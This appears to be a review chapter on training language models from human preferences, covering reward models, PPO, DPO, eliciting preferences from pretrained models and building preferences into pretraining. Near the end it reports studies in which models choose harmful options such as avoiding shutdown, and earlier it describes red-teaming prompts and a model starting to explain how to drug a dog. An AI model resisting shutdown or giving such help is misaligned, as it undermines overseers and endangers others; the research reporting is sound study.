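Training a reward model takes little computation compared with pretraining. For the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs in one pass over about 5,000 choices in batches of eight, or roughly 600 updates, while BERT's pretraining took a million. The main constraint is people's time, so it matters which texts they compare. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a comparison adds little information when its outcome is nearly certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so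 a pair on which people split evenly gives about 25 times as much information as a similar pair on which 99% agree. The developer has to guess which pairs will divide people. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random.

### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is to score existing texts, such as replies that several support agents have drafted, and rank them by score.

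Best-of-*n* selection adds a generator, which writes *n* replies to a request, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Meena's developers similarly drew 20 samples, but they kept the most probable one instead of using a learned score. The method doesn't change the generator, so it can only find good replies that the generator already writes occasionally. If 1% of the generator's replies are good, a set of 16 contains at least one good reply 15% of the time, and a set of 128 does so 72% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues found that gains on a dialogue task levelled off at about 128 samples. They call the method impractical for everyday use because every request requires *n* replies.

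The third option is to train the generator to write high-scoring replies. Ordinary gradient methods can't do this directly, because the generator picks whole tokens, which don't change smoothly with its parameters. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Their generator wrote two million texts during training, far more than people could have judged.

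A generator that pursued the score alone would soon produce text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with the review classifier as the reward, and GPT-2 wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" To prevent this, they subtracted a KL penalty from the score. Let ρ be the starting model and π the model in training. The generator's reward for a reply is

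*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is about 3β. Averaged over the generator's own replies, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model, the same measure that pretraining minimises between the corpus and the model.

The penalty also helps preserve qualities that raters ignore. In the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a programming error that reversed the signs of both parts of the reward, the score and the penalty. The resulting model wrote fluent but sexually explicit text whatever the opening, because raters had marked down such text heavily and the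 reversed score rewarded it. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

### What the penalised objective leads to

The best possible generator under this objective has an exact formula. For each request, training tries to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from ρ to π, and the solution is

π*(*y*|*x*) = ρ(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

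The number *Z*(*x*) is the sum of ρ(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, take logarithms and solve for the score:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π*(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log *Z*(*x*) − β Σ π(*y*|*x*) log [π(*y*|*x*) / π*(*y*|*x*)]

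The left-hand term doesn't depend on π. The sum is a KL divergence, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting model gives the customer one of three replies, with the invented probabilities below. The rewards are the earlier scores, each minus 0.2, which does not change the result.

| Reply | Reward | Starting probability | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
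| Curt refusal | 0 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Polite refusal | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Polite refusal with offer of repair | 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

With β at 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by *e*⁰, *e*¹ and *e*³, which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 2.01. Dividing by their sum, 3.25, gives about 0.22, 0.17 and 0.62. The polite refusal becomes slightly less probable, even though it has a higher reward than the curt one, because the offer of repair gains so much probability. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small β puts nearly all the probability on the reply with the highest reward, which is dangerous if the reward is wrong.

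This kind of training also depends heavily on pretraining. Because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and a very improbable one needs a very high reward to become common.

No one can compute *Z*(*x*), which sums over every possible reply, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate the solution. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close this comes by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with the review classifier as the reward. They estimated the best possible result by sampling many texts and reweighting them. After training on two million texts, the generator was still well short of that result, but more training closed most of the gap.

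### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The equation for the score above expresses *r* in terms of the generator's own probabilities, apart from the unknown *Z*(*x*). But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same request, so β log *Z*(*x*) cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

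*L* = −log σ(β log [π(*y*_w|*x*) / ρ(*y*_w|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*_l|*x*) / ρ(*y*_l|*x*)])

The developer can minimise this loss with ordinary gradient methods on a fixed set of comparisons. Training doesn't require reinforcement learning or new text from the generator.

When training starts, π equals ρ, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training multiplies the probability of the chosen reply by 1.65 and that of the rejected reply by 0.61. The logarithms are then 0.5 and −0.5, their difference is 1, and the loss is 0.31, as in the reward model example. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model's text can degenerate.

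A generator trained this way contains its own reward model. In the table's β = 1 column, dividing each new probability by its starting probability and taking the logarithm gives −1.18, −0.18 and 1.82. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 3, each minus log *Z*(*x*), which is 1.18.

DPO's developers tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for those from PPO, a reinforcement learning method. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant improvement. This supports training on comparisons, because it suggests that the model learns something from the rejected text that it can't learn from good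 examples.

One drawback of DPO, according to Zhao, is that it learns only from texts already in the comparison set, whereas reinforcement learning scores the generator's latest writing. If the generator drifts towards a kind of reply that nobody compared, DPO gets no signal about it unless the developer collects new comparisons. Zhao also lists variants that change other parts of the loss. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two replies, because DPO's loss can keep rewarding a wider gap when raters always agree. KTO learns from single replies that people marked as good or bad. SimPO drops the starting model and uses the average log probability per token as the score.

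### Where BERT fits

BERT can serve as the reward model. The developer feeds in the request and reply together, takes the output vector of the special token at the start, and adds a layer with 768 weights that turns it into one score. The Bradley-Terry loss then works as it does for GPT-2, as long as the request and reply fit into BERT's 512 tokens. The model can rank existing texts or choose the best of *n* replies from a generator. It can also supply the score in reinforcement learning, because the reward model and the generator can be different kinds of network. For example, the review classifier that Ziegler and colleagues used to train GPT-2 had only six layers.

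BERT can't be the model that learns to write replies, because the KL penalty and the DPO loss both need π(*y*|*x*), the probability of a whole reply, and a masked model provides only a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. A developer could use the pseudo-log-likelihood in the DPO formula to train a model that ranks replies, but a new linear layer on BERT can rank them with one pass through the network instead of one per token.

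## The case that pretrained models already contain the preferences

A few thousand comparisons were enough to change how GPT-2 continued stories, whereas pretraining takes billions of words. One explanation is that pretraining had already taught the network what people like, and the comparisons only taught it to use that knowledge. If so, developers could focus on drawing out the knowledge, which researchers call elicitation, and collect far fewer comparisons.

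The argument is that a corpus already shows what people like and dislike. Suppose some web pages quote a shop's reply and then the customer's reaction. After "No refunds on worn shoes," the customer usually complains, and after an offer to repair the shoes, the customer usually says thanks. A model that predicts these reactions well has a lower loss, so pretraining pushes it to learn which replies people dislike. Reviews, advice columns and apologies provide many more such cases. A masked model learns from them too, for example when the training program hides "rude" in "What a rude answer". Because the corpus is much larger than any set of human comparisons, it may also record people's values in more detail.

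### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for this knowledge in the vectors of BERT-large. Of the 64 verbs they chose, 24 name things people generally approve of, such as "smile" and "thank", and 24 name harmful acts, such as "murder" and "slander". The other 16 include "eat", "travel" and "divorce". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I smile?" and "Is it okay to smile?", and averaged the sentence vectors to get one vector per verb.

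The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A new phrase's score is the dot product *u* · *m*, where *u* is the phrase's vector and *m* is that direction. They rescaled the scores so that "kill people" scored −1. The direction accounted for 26% of the variation among the verbs and ran from killing at one end to congratulating at the other, even though the calculation used no labels for good and bad.

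To test the scores, 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 crowd workers from ten countries answered yes or no to 117 questions about actions. BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the crowd workers'. In the table, 1 means everyone answered yes and −1 means everyone answered no.

| Action | BERT's score | Students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
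| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The scores take some account of context, since killing time scores as acceptable and killing people does not. But eating meat scores as badly as stealing, and helping old people scores as barely positive. Schramowski and colleagues also found that BERT sometimes mishandles negation, a serious fault in a moral score because "not" can reverse a judgement.

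The same direction can also be used to compare texts. In 966 pairs of short statements, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person, it picked the more acceptable statement 84% of the time without any training on that dataset. The researchers also used it to control GPT-2 by removing candidate tokens that would push the text's score below zero. For prompts that already leaned towards toxic language, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among several fell from 71% to 31%.

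This is strong evidence that a BERT-scale encoder can represent what people approve of, though that ability may not come entirely from pretraining. The vectors came from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs that people had labelled for how their meanings relate. The direction also measures approval of actions, which is only part of what makes one text better than another. For example, a summary that wrongly calls Daniel "David" describes the same actions as an accurate one.

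### Steering generators with a few examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the elicitation view on LLaMa, a generator with 65 billion parameters, about 190 times as many as BERT-large. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for this later training.

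"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMa on 1,000 requests and replies with the ordinary next-token loss, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from wikiHow and online forums, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new requests. The workers preferred LIMA's reply or called it a tie in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMa fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

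Further experiments supported the idea that a little training can bring out an existing ability. LIMA's training examples contained no conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies in test conversations failed. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training set, only 1 reply in 46 failed. But more examples of the same kind did not help. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on up to 16 times as many forum answers, ChatGPT's grades for its replies stayed level.

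Zhou and colleagues also observed that LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 forum examples outside the training set rose as fine-tuning went on. Rising perplexity is usually a sign of overfitting, yet ChatGPT gave LIMA's replies higher grades as well. The researchers couldn't use perplexity to decide when to stop, so they chose the final version by hand, based on replies to 50 requests.

People's preferences had shaped LIMA's training data, so its success doesn't show that human preferences are unnecessary. The researchers took only the top answer to each question on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and only if votes had given it a score of at least 10. They also picked stories by hand from the most upvoted posts on Reddit. LIMA therefore learned from texts that people had already judged better than the alternatives, even though the loss never used the rejected ones. The comparison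 with DaVinci003 also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models started from different pretrained networks.

The results were also weaker on safety. Only 13 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious requests. When asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, it recommended a medicine and began to explain the dose.

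A developer can also try to elicit good replies with a prompt alone. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes URIAL, a method that leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and puts the same general instructions and three example exchanges before every request. The generator then predicts what would follow. With ordinary examples, people often disliked the replies even when they contained no factual errors, so URIAL's developers put human judgement into the prompt by rewriting the examples in a style that people prefer.

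Later work disputes the claim that tuning changes only style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school maths or questions that require several facts. The task-specific models were far more accurate, so fine-tuning affects whether an answer is right as well as how it sounds. The task examples could still have drawn out an existing ability, since 1,000 may be too few to teach maths from nothing.

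In the same experiment, the LIMA-style model won more head-to-head comparisons on maths than the task-specific model, although many of its answers were wrong. Preference results like LIMA's can therefore overstate how much a model has learned to do. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a pretrained generator and its chatbot version lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial.

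### Probability as a reward

A stronger version of this view is that a generator already contains a reward model, which a developer can compute from the generator's probabilities. It draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do, assuming they act effectively to get it. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to extract rewards while fine-tuning language models. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argued that any model trained on next-token prediction defines a reward without further training.

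Let *s* be the text so far, *a* the next token, and *s*′ the text with *a* added. A generator computes a number *f*(*s*, *a*) for each possible token and turns these into probabilities:

π(*a*|*s*) = exp *f*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *f*(*s*, *b*)

where the sum runs over every token *b* in the vocabulary. Now suppose that people write in the same way, so that the probability of their choosing a token is proportional to the exponential of its worth. A token's worth is its own reward plus the value of the text that can follow. The worths that best explain the corpus are the ones that make its tokens most probable. Next-token training maximises the same quantity, so the generator's numbers *f* are a solution.

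The value of the text so far is *V*(*s*) = log Σ exp *f*(*s*, *b*). Subtracting the value of what follows from a token's worth leaves the token's own reward:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *f*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*′) = log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′)

When these rewards are added up over a whole reply *y* to a request *x*, each value cancels with the next. If the value at the end of the reply is zero, this leaves

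*r*(*x*, *y*) = log π(*y*|*x*) + *V*(*x*)

*V*(*x*) is the same for every reply to a request, so ranking replies by this reward means ranking them by probability. The earlier objections to probability as a measure of quality therefore all apply. For example, the summary that named the wrong friend leads the oddly worded true one by 2 nats, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer it 88% of the time. Each added token also lowers the total log probability, so the reward tends to favour short replies, such as the curt refusal.

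The weak point is the assumption about writers, which implies that people write a text more often only because they value it more. If a corpus gives Australia's capital as Sydney 30% of the time, the reward implies that 30% of people would prefer that answer to Canberra, but those writers were mistaken. People also write curt refusals because they are busy, and they repeat some phrases because the occasions for them come up often.

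Li and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards could explain the same writing, so they prove a bound on predicted preferences instead of on the reward itself. With their scaling constant set to 1, the predictions differ from the true preferences by at most *H*ε/2, where *H* is the number of tokens in a reply and ε is the model's largest error in the log probability of any token. Even if ε were 0.01, the bound for a 200-token reply would be 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so the theorem guarantees very little for replies of ordinary length.

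In their experiments, the reward picked the better reply in 70.2% of the pairs in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained on preferences. It did much better than those models on chat, but worse than the best of them on maths and code. On the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, about the same as chance. The probabilities came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generator already tuned to follow instructions, so the test doesn't show how much of the result comes from pretraining.

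The researchers also used the reward for reinforcement learning. With no KL penalty, the generator that earned the highest average reward would always write the most probable reply, which is what beam search looks for. They kept a small penalty and trained the model on maths problems, and its average score on five maths tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Maths, like translation, leaves little room for different good answers, so the result may not carry over to stories or advice.

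### What reward models inherit

If pretraining gives a model preferences, some of them might survive training on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

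One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same comparisons. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variants of "Love". Across the ten models, the Llama-based ones ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. They differed only in degree, since the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more words about relationships than about achievement, 3.7 to 2.3 on average.

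The researchers found the same split in the token probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any tuning. They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing. On another dataset, removing most of the difference took about 100,000 comparisons, and a gap still remained between reward models built from a third family, Qwen, and those built from the other two.

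Pretraining is a likely source of the gap, since the pretrained models show a matching split. It may not be the only source, because these training runs started from instruction-tuned models. One-word answers are also a narrow test. Still, the results are good evidence that a reward model's scores reflect more than the comparisons used to train it.

They also complicate the elicitation view, because Llama and Gemma were both trained on huge amounts of human writing yet produced different rankings. Drawing out what a model has learned therefore does not give a single record of what people value. The families did not become more alike with size, either. When Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew as the models got larger. Training on the same comparisons did bring the two reward models closer.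 The Gemma-based one raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words such as "families".

### Why a readable preference may not be enough

The main reply to the elicitation view is that a model can represent a preference without following it. Pretraining pushes a model to learn that customers dislike curt refusals, because this helps it predict their complaints. But the same loss pushes the model to write curt refusals as often as shops do, and representing customers' feelings more accurately would not change that.

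Schramowski and colleagues gave GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, the answers to "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?" and then asked it their other survey questions. Its answers matched the majority's on 86% of them, against 54% for random answers. Yet when GPT-3 continued a standard set of prompts, 12% of them led to at least one highly toxic continuation, compared with 10% for GPT-2.

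BERT shows a similar mismatch. On the moral direction, harming animals scores −1.0, the same score as killing people. But when BERT filled the blank in "Harming animals is a ____ behavior", it gave "social" a higher probability than "criminal". It also gave "dangerous" a higher probability than "good" for the blank after "Helping old people is a". Some of the mismatch may come from the extra fine-tuning of Sentence-BERT, which supplied the vectors but did not fill the blanks.

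Choosing how to read out a preference also takes human judgement. The moral direction appeared because the researchers had picked many verbs that people clearly approve or disapprove of. When they repeated the analysis with three random sets of common verbs, the correlations with the students' answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. They needed the survey to see that the last direction was useless, because it accounted for almost as much of the variation in its set (14.1%) as the leading direction did in the first (14.6%). Principal component analysis also doesn't determine which end of a direction is good, so a person has to decide.

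Prompts involve the same kind of choice. Li and colleagues gave their reward different instructions and tested it on the preferences of people in different fields. It picked the preferred reply for 77% of the academic examples when instructed to judge as an academic would, but for only 30% of them when given an instruction suited to entertainment. The generator had evidently learned about both sets of preferences, but the developer had to choose between them.

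Supporters of elicitation can fairly say that 64 verbs or three example exchanges require much less human effort than tens of thousands of comparisons. That saving is real where people largely agree, as they do about murder. But the students were evenly split on eating meat, while most of the crowd workers approved of it, so a developer who wanted to correct BERT's score of −0.6 would first have to decide whose answer to use.

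## The case for putting preferences into pretraining

Elicitation and training on comparisons both start with a pretrained model, which has already learned to write insults, falsehoods and curt refusals about as often as they appear in its corpus. Some researchers think developers should build preferences into pretraining, so that a model doesn't first learn what people reject and then have to unlearn it.

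Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest early test of putting preferences into pretraining, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They doubted the usual ways of preventing unwanted text. Safety filters on a finished model's output miss a lot of it. Fine-tuning has to override what the network learned from its corpus, and large networks are especially slow to forget. Deleting all the bad text before training makes models less capable and can amplify social biases. They therefore wanted a model that learns from bad text without imitating it.

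They trained language models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million parameters, starting from random weights. Each run used 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that scaling research recommends for a model of that size.

### Programs that stood in for people

Despite the paper's title, programs supplied all the scores. The three tasks were avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal details such as phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. For offensive language, a classifier called Detoxify gave each sentence a probability of being toxic. Detoxify is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT. A tool called Scrubadub counted the personal details it detected in each sentence, and a style checker counted PEP 8 violations in each line of code. The reward *R* was the negative of the toxicity probability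 or of the count per character.

These scores are stand-ins for human preference, and some are poor. Detoxify comes closest, because it was trained on online comments that people labelled. Scrubadub's name detector also counts places and organisations, so a harmless sentence about Paris can get a worse score. The style checker measures tidiness, and tidy code can still give wrong answers. All three programs also rate texts one at a time instead of comparing them.

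The researchers had little choice because there was so much text. At 200 words a minute, one person would need about 100 years of full-time work to read 3.32 billion tokens once.

### Five changes to the training objective

Let *s* be a segment (a sentence or a line of code) and *p*(*s*) its probability given the text before it. The table gives the loss for each method, where *t* is a threshold and α and β are settings the researchers tuned.

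| Method | Loss on a segment *s* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | −log *p*(*s*) |
| Filtering | −log *p*(*s*) if the document's average reward exceeds *t*, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | −log *p*(marker and *s*) |
| Unlikelihood | −log *p*(*s*) if *R*(*s*) exceeds *t*, otherwise −α Σ log(1 − *p*(token)) |
| Reward-weighted regression | −exp(*R*(*s*)/β) log *p*(*s*) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | −α Σ exp(*A*(token)/β) log *p*(token) + (1 − α) Σ (*V* − *R*(*s*))² |

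Filtering discards whole documents and repeats the remaining ones until the token budget runs out. The network learns nothing from the discarded text.

Unlikelihood training keeps the bad segments but trains the network to give their tokens low probabilities. With α at 1, a token in an insult adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. But insults consist largely of ordinary words such as "you" and "are", and the loss lowers the probabilities of those words too.

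Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but gives better segments more weight. For toxicity, β was 1 and the reward ran from −1 to 0, so the weights ran from 0.37 to 1. The most toxic sentence in the corpus still counted more than a third as much as a harmless one. Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward with *A* = *R*(*s*) − *V*, where *V* is the reward that an extra output layer predicts at each token. A segment that is better than expected, such as a civil sentence in an angry thread, then gets more weight.

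### Conditional training, step by step

Conditional training changes the corpus but not the loss. The training program scores every segment, then puts a good marker before those that pass a threshold and a bad marker before the rest. Suppose a web page reads: "I asked for a refund on worn shoes. The clerk was a complete idiot. They offered me a repair." If Detoxify gives the middle sentence a toxicity probability of 0.97 and the other two 0.0003, only the middle sentence gets a bad marker. The actual thresholds were strict. A sentence was marked bad if its toxicity probability was above 0.00056, and in the other tasks a single personal detail or style violation was enough.

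The network then learns by ordinary next-token prediction on the marked text, including the markers. It learns that "idiot" is more probable after a bad marker than after a good one, but still learns what the word means and where people use it. Leaving 1% of segments unmarked made the model slightly better at predicting unmarked text.

To generate text, the developer starts with the marker for good text and lets the model continue. In the two tasks with ordinary prose, the researchers also set the probability of both markers to zero so that the model couldn't switch to a bad segment partway through.

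Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, explains the effect as conditioning on evidence about preferences. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(text | good) = *p*(text) × *p*(good | text) / *p*(good)

In the RLHF example, the shop's replies had starting probabilities of 0.70 for a curt refusal, 0.20 for a polite one and 0.10 for a polite one with an offer of repair. If 10% of curt replies and 90% of the others earn a good marker, multiplying each starting probability by its rate gives 0.07, 0.18 and 0.09. Dividing by their sum gives the probabilities among replies marked good, which are about 0.21, 0.53 and 0.26. The curt refusal is no longer the most common reply, but the plain polite refusal is still twice as common as the offer of repair, as it was in the corpus, because both earn the good marker equally often. A reward model could score the offer higher,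 but two markers only separate acceptable text from unacceptable text.

### Cleaner text from small models

Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with the same programs that had scored the corpus. The average toxicity probability from Detoxify was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The model therefore learned what Detoxify measures, but this test can't detect offensive text that Detoxify misses.

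Conditional training had the best scores except on code style, where filtering did better. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity sharply but barely helped with the other tasks. The reward-weighted methods were only slightly better than ordinary pretraining.

The researchers measured the KL divergence between each model and GPT-3 to check general ability. In every task, no other changed objective beat conditional training on both this measure and the score. They also fine-tuned the prose models on the GLUE language tests. The GLUE results are the closest guide to what each objective might do to a network like BERT, because GLUE tests a network's vectors instead of the text it generates.

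| Pretraining method | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal-detail models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression on toxicity lost most of the benefit of pretraining. The weighting may not be the only cause. On this task, the two weighted methods made a sixteenth as many updates as the others because they used batches of 1,024 instead of 64.

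The researchers then red-teamed the models by attacking them with prompts meant to draw out bad text. InstructGPT wrote the prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. On toxicity and personal details, the conditional model's average score after the last round was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But the scores of all the models trained with feedback kept rising from round to round, and the averages don't show the worst cases. On personal details, the most effective prompt against the conditional model, a list of placeholder email addresses, drew out 0.058 details per character, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the ordinary model.

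Korbak names two exceptions to conditional training's lead. Unlikelihood training resisted the toxicity attacks better, but its model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the weighted methods also matched or beat conditional training.

### Learning it first or learning it later

To test the claim about unlearning, Korbak and colleagues began pretraining models with the ordinary objective, then switched them to the new objectives for the rest of the budget. They switched some models halfway through, which left about 1.6 billion tokens for fine-tuning, and others after 90%, which left about 330 million. Both fine-tuning phases are long by normal standards, since the fine-tuning runs they cite used 0.1% to 1.6% of the pretraining budget.

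Conditional training from the start beat both the halfway switch and the late switch on all three tasks. On personal details it scored 0.0013, against 0.0018 for the halfway switch and 0.0023 for the late one. (The paper gives the late budget as 3.3 billion tokens here, evidently by mistake.) In the attacks on personal details, the model trained this way from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

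This is good evidence that more training on scored text gives cleaner output. It is weaker evidence that the order matters, because the model trained on scored text from the start was trained on ten times as many scored tokens as the model that switched late. The researchers conclude that the result depends closely on the quantity of feedback. The only alternative they compared with pretraining was supervised fine-tuning. They tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse, so the experiment doesn't show how conditional training would compare with a well-tuned RLHF run.

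### Rewriting the corpus

Recent work uses larger models and changes the training text itself. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained generative models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their classifiers, trained on labels from GPT-4-type models, rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text rated 1 to 3 to include explanations of the harm, and turned text rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. It then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics.

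The researchers also adapted the idea of a marker by inserting a harm tag at 5% of positions throughout unsafe text. During generation, a modified beam search drops the half of the candidate texts most likely to be followed by the tag.

After safety fine-tuning, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again on school maths, which contains nothing harmful. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

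| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tags and the modified search | 8.4% |

Using the tags only in fine-tuning gave about 30%. This supports the view that later corrections are shallow, because a little unrelated training undid much of the ordinary model's safety.

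Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added examples of good behaviour instead of treating the bad ones. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter generators on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion of higher-quality text. About 1% of the training text was millions of articles, stories and other documents, written by language models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The test questions offered a good option and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions without them. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the share from 45% to 51% on the matched questions but had no effect on the unmatched ones.

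The benefit persisted after fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and Tice and colleagues note that the answers measure a tendency rather than conduct in a realistic task.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using comparisons within pretraining. Its method splits documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, an already fine-tuned model judges the original text, a rewritten version and several attempts by the model in training. DPO then trains the latter model to prefer the best candidate to the worst. In continued pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2, the new model's text won up to 86.3% of quality comparisons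 with text from a model trained the usual way. But one of the judges had learned quality from pairs of a human text and a version deliberately degraded using another language model, so even these comparisons were not people's choices.

### How early is early enough?

This leaves open whether preferences must come at the start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) separated timing from quantity. A language model wrote first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, for about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging each document against a written set of values. One model was pretrained with the comments throughout, and another with the comments only near the end. Exactly the same tokens contributed to the loss in both cases.

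The early version chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one when both had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was about 4 points, so experiments on BERT-scale models could easily miss the effect. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones against attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests.

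Tice and colleagues found less reason to start early. After fine-tuning, models that had the good examples throughout chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time. Models that had them only in an extra final stage, about 1% of training, chose it 15.2% of the time, even though they had a tenth as much added text. The researchers could not repeat runs with different random starting values because of the cost, so the two-point gap may be due to chance.

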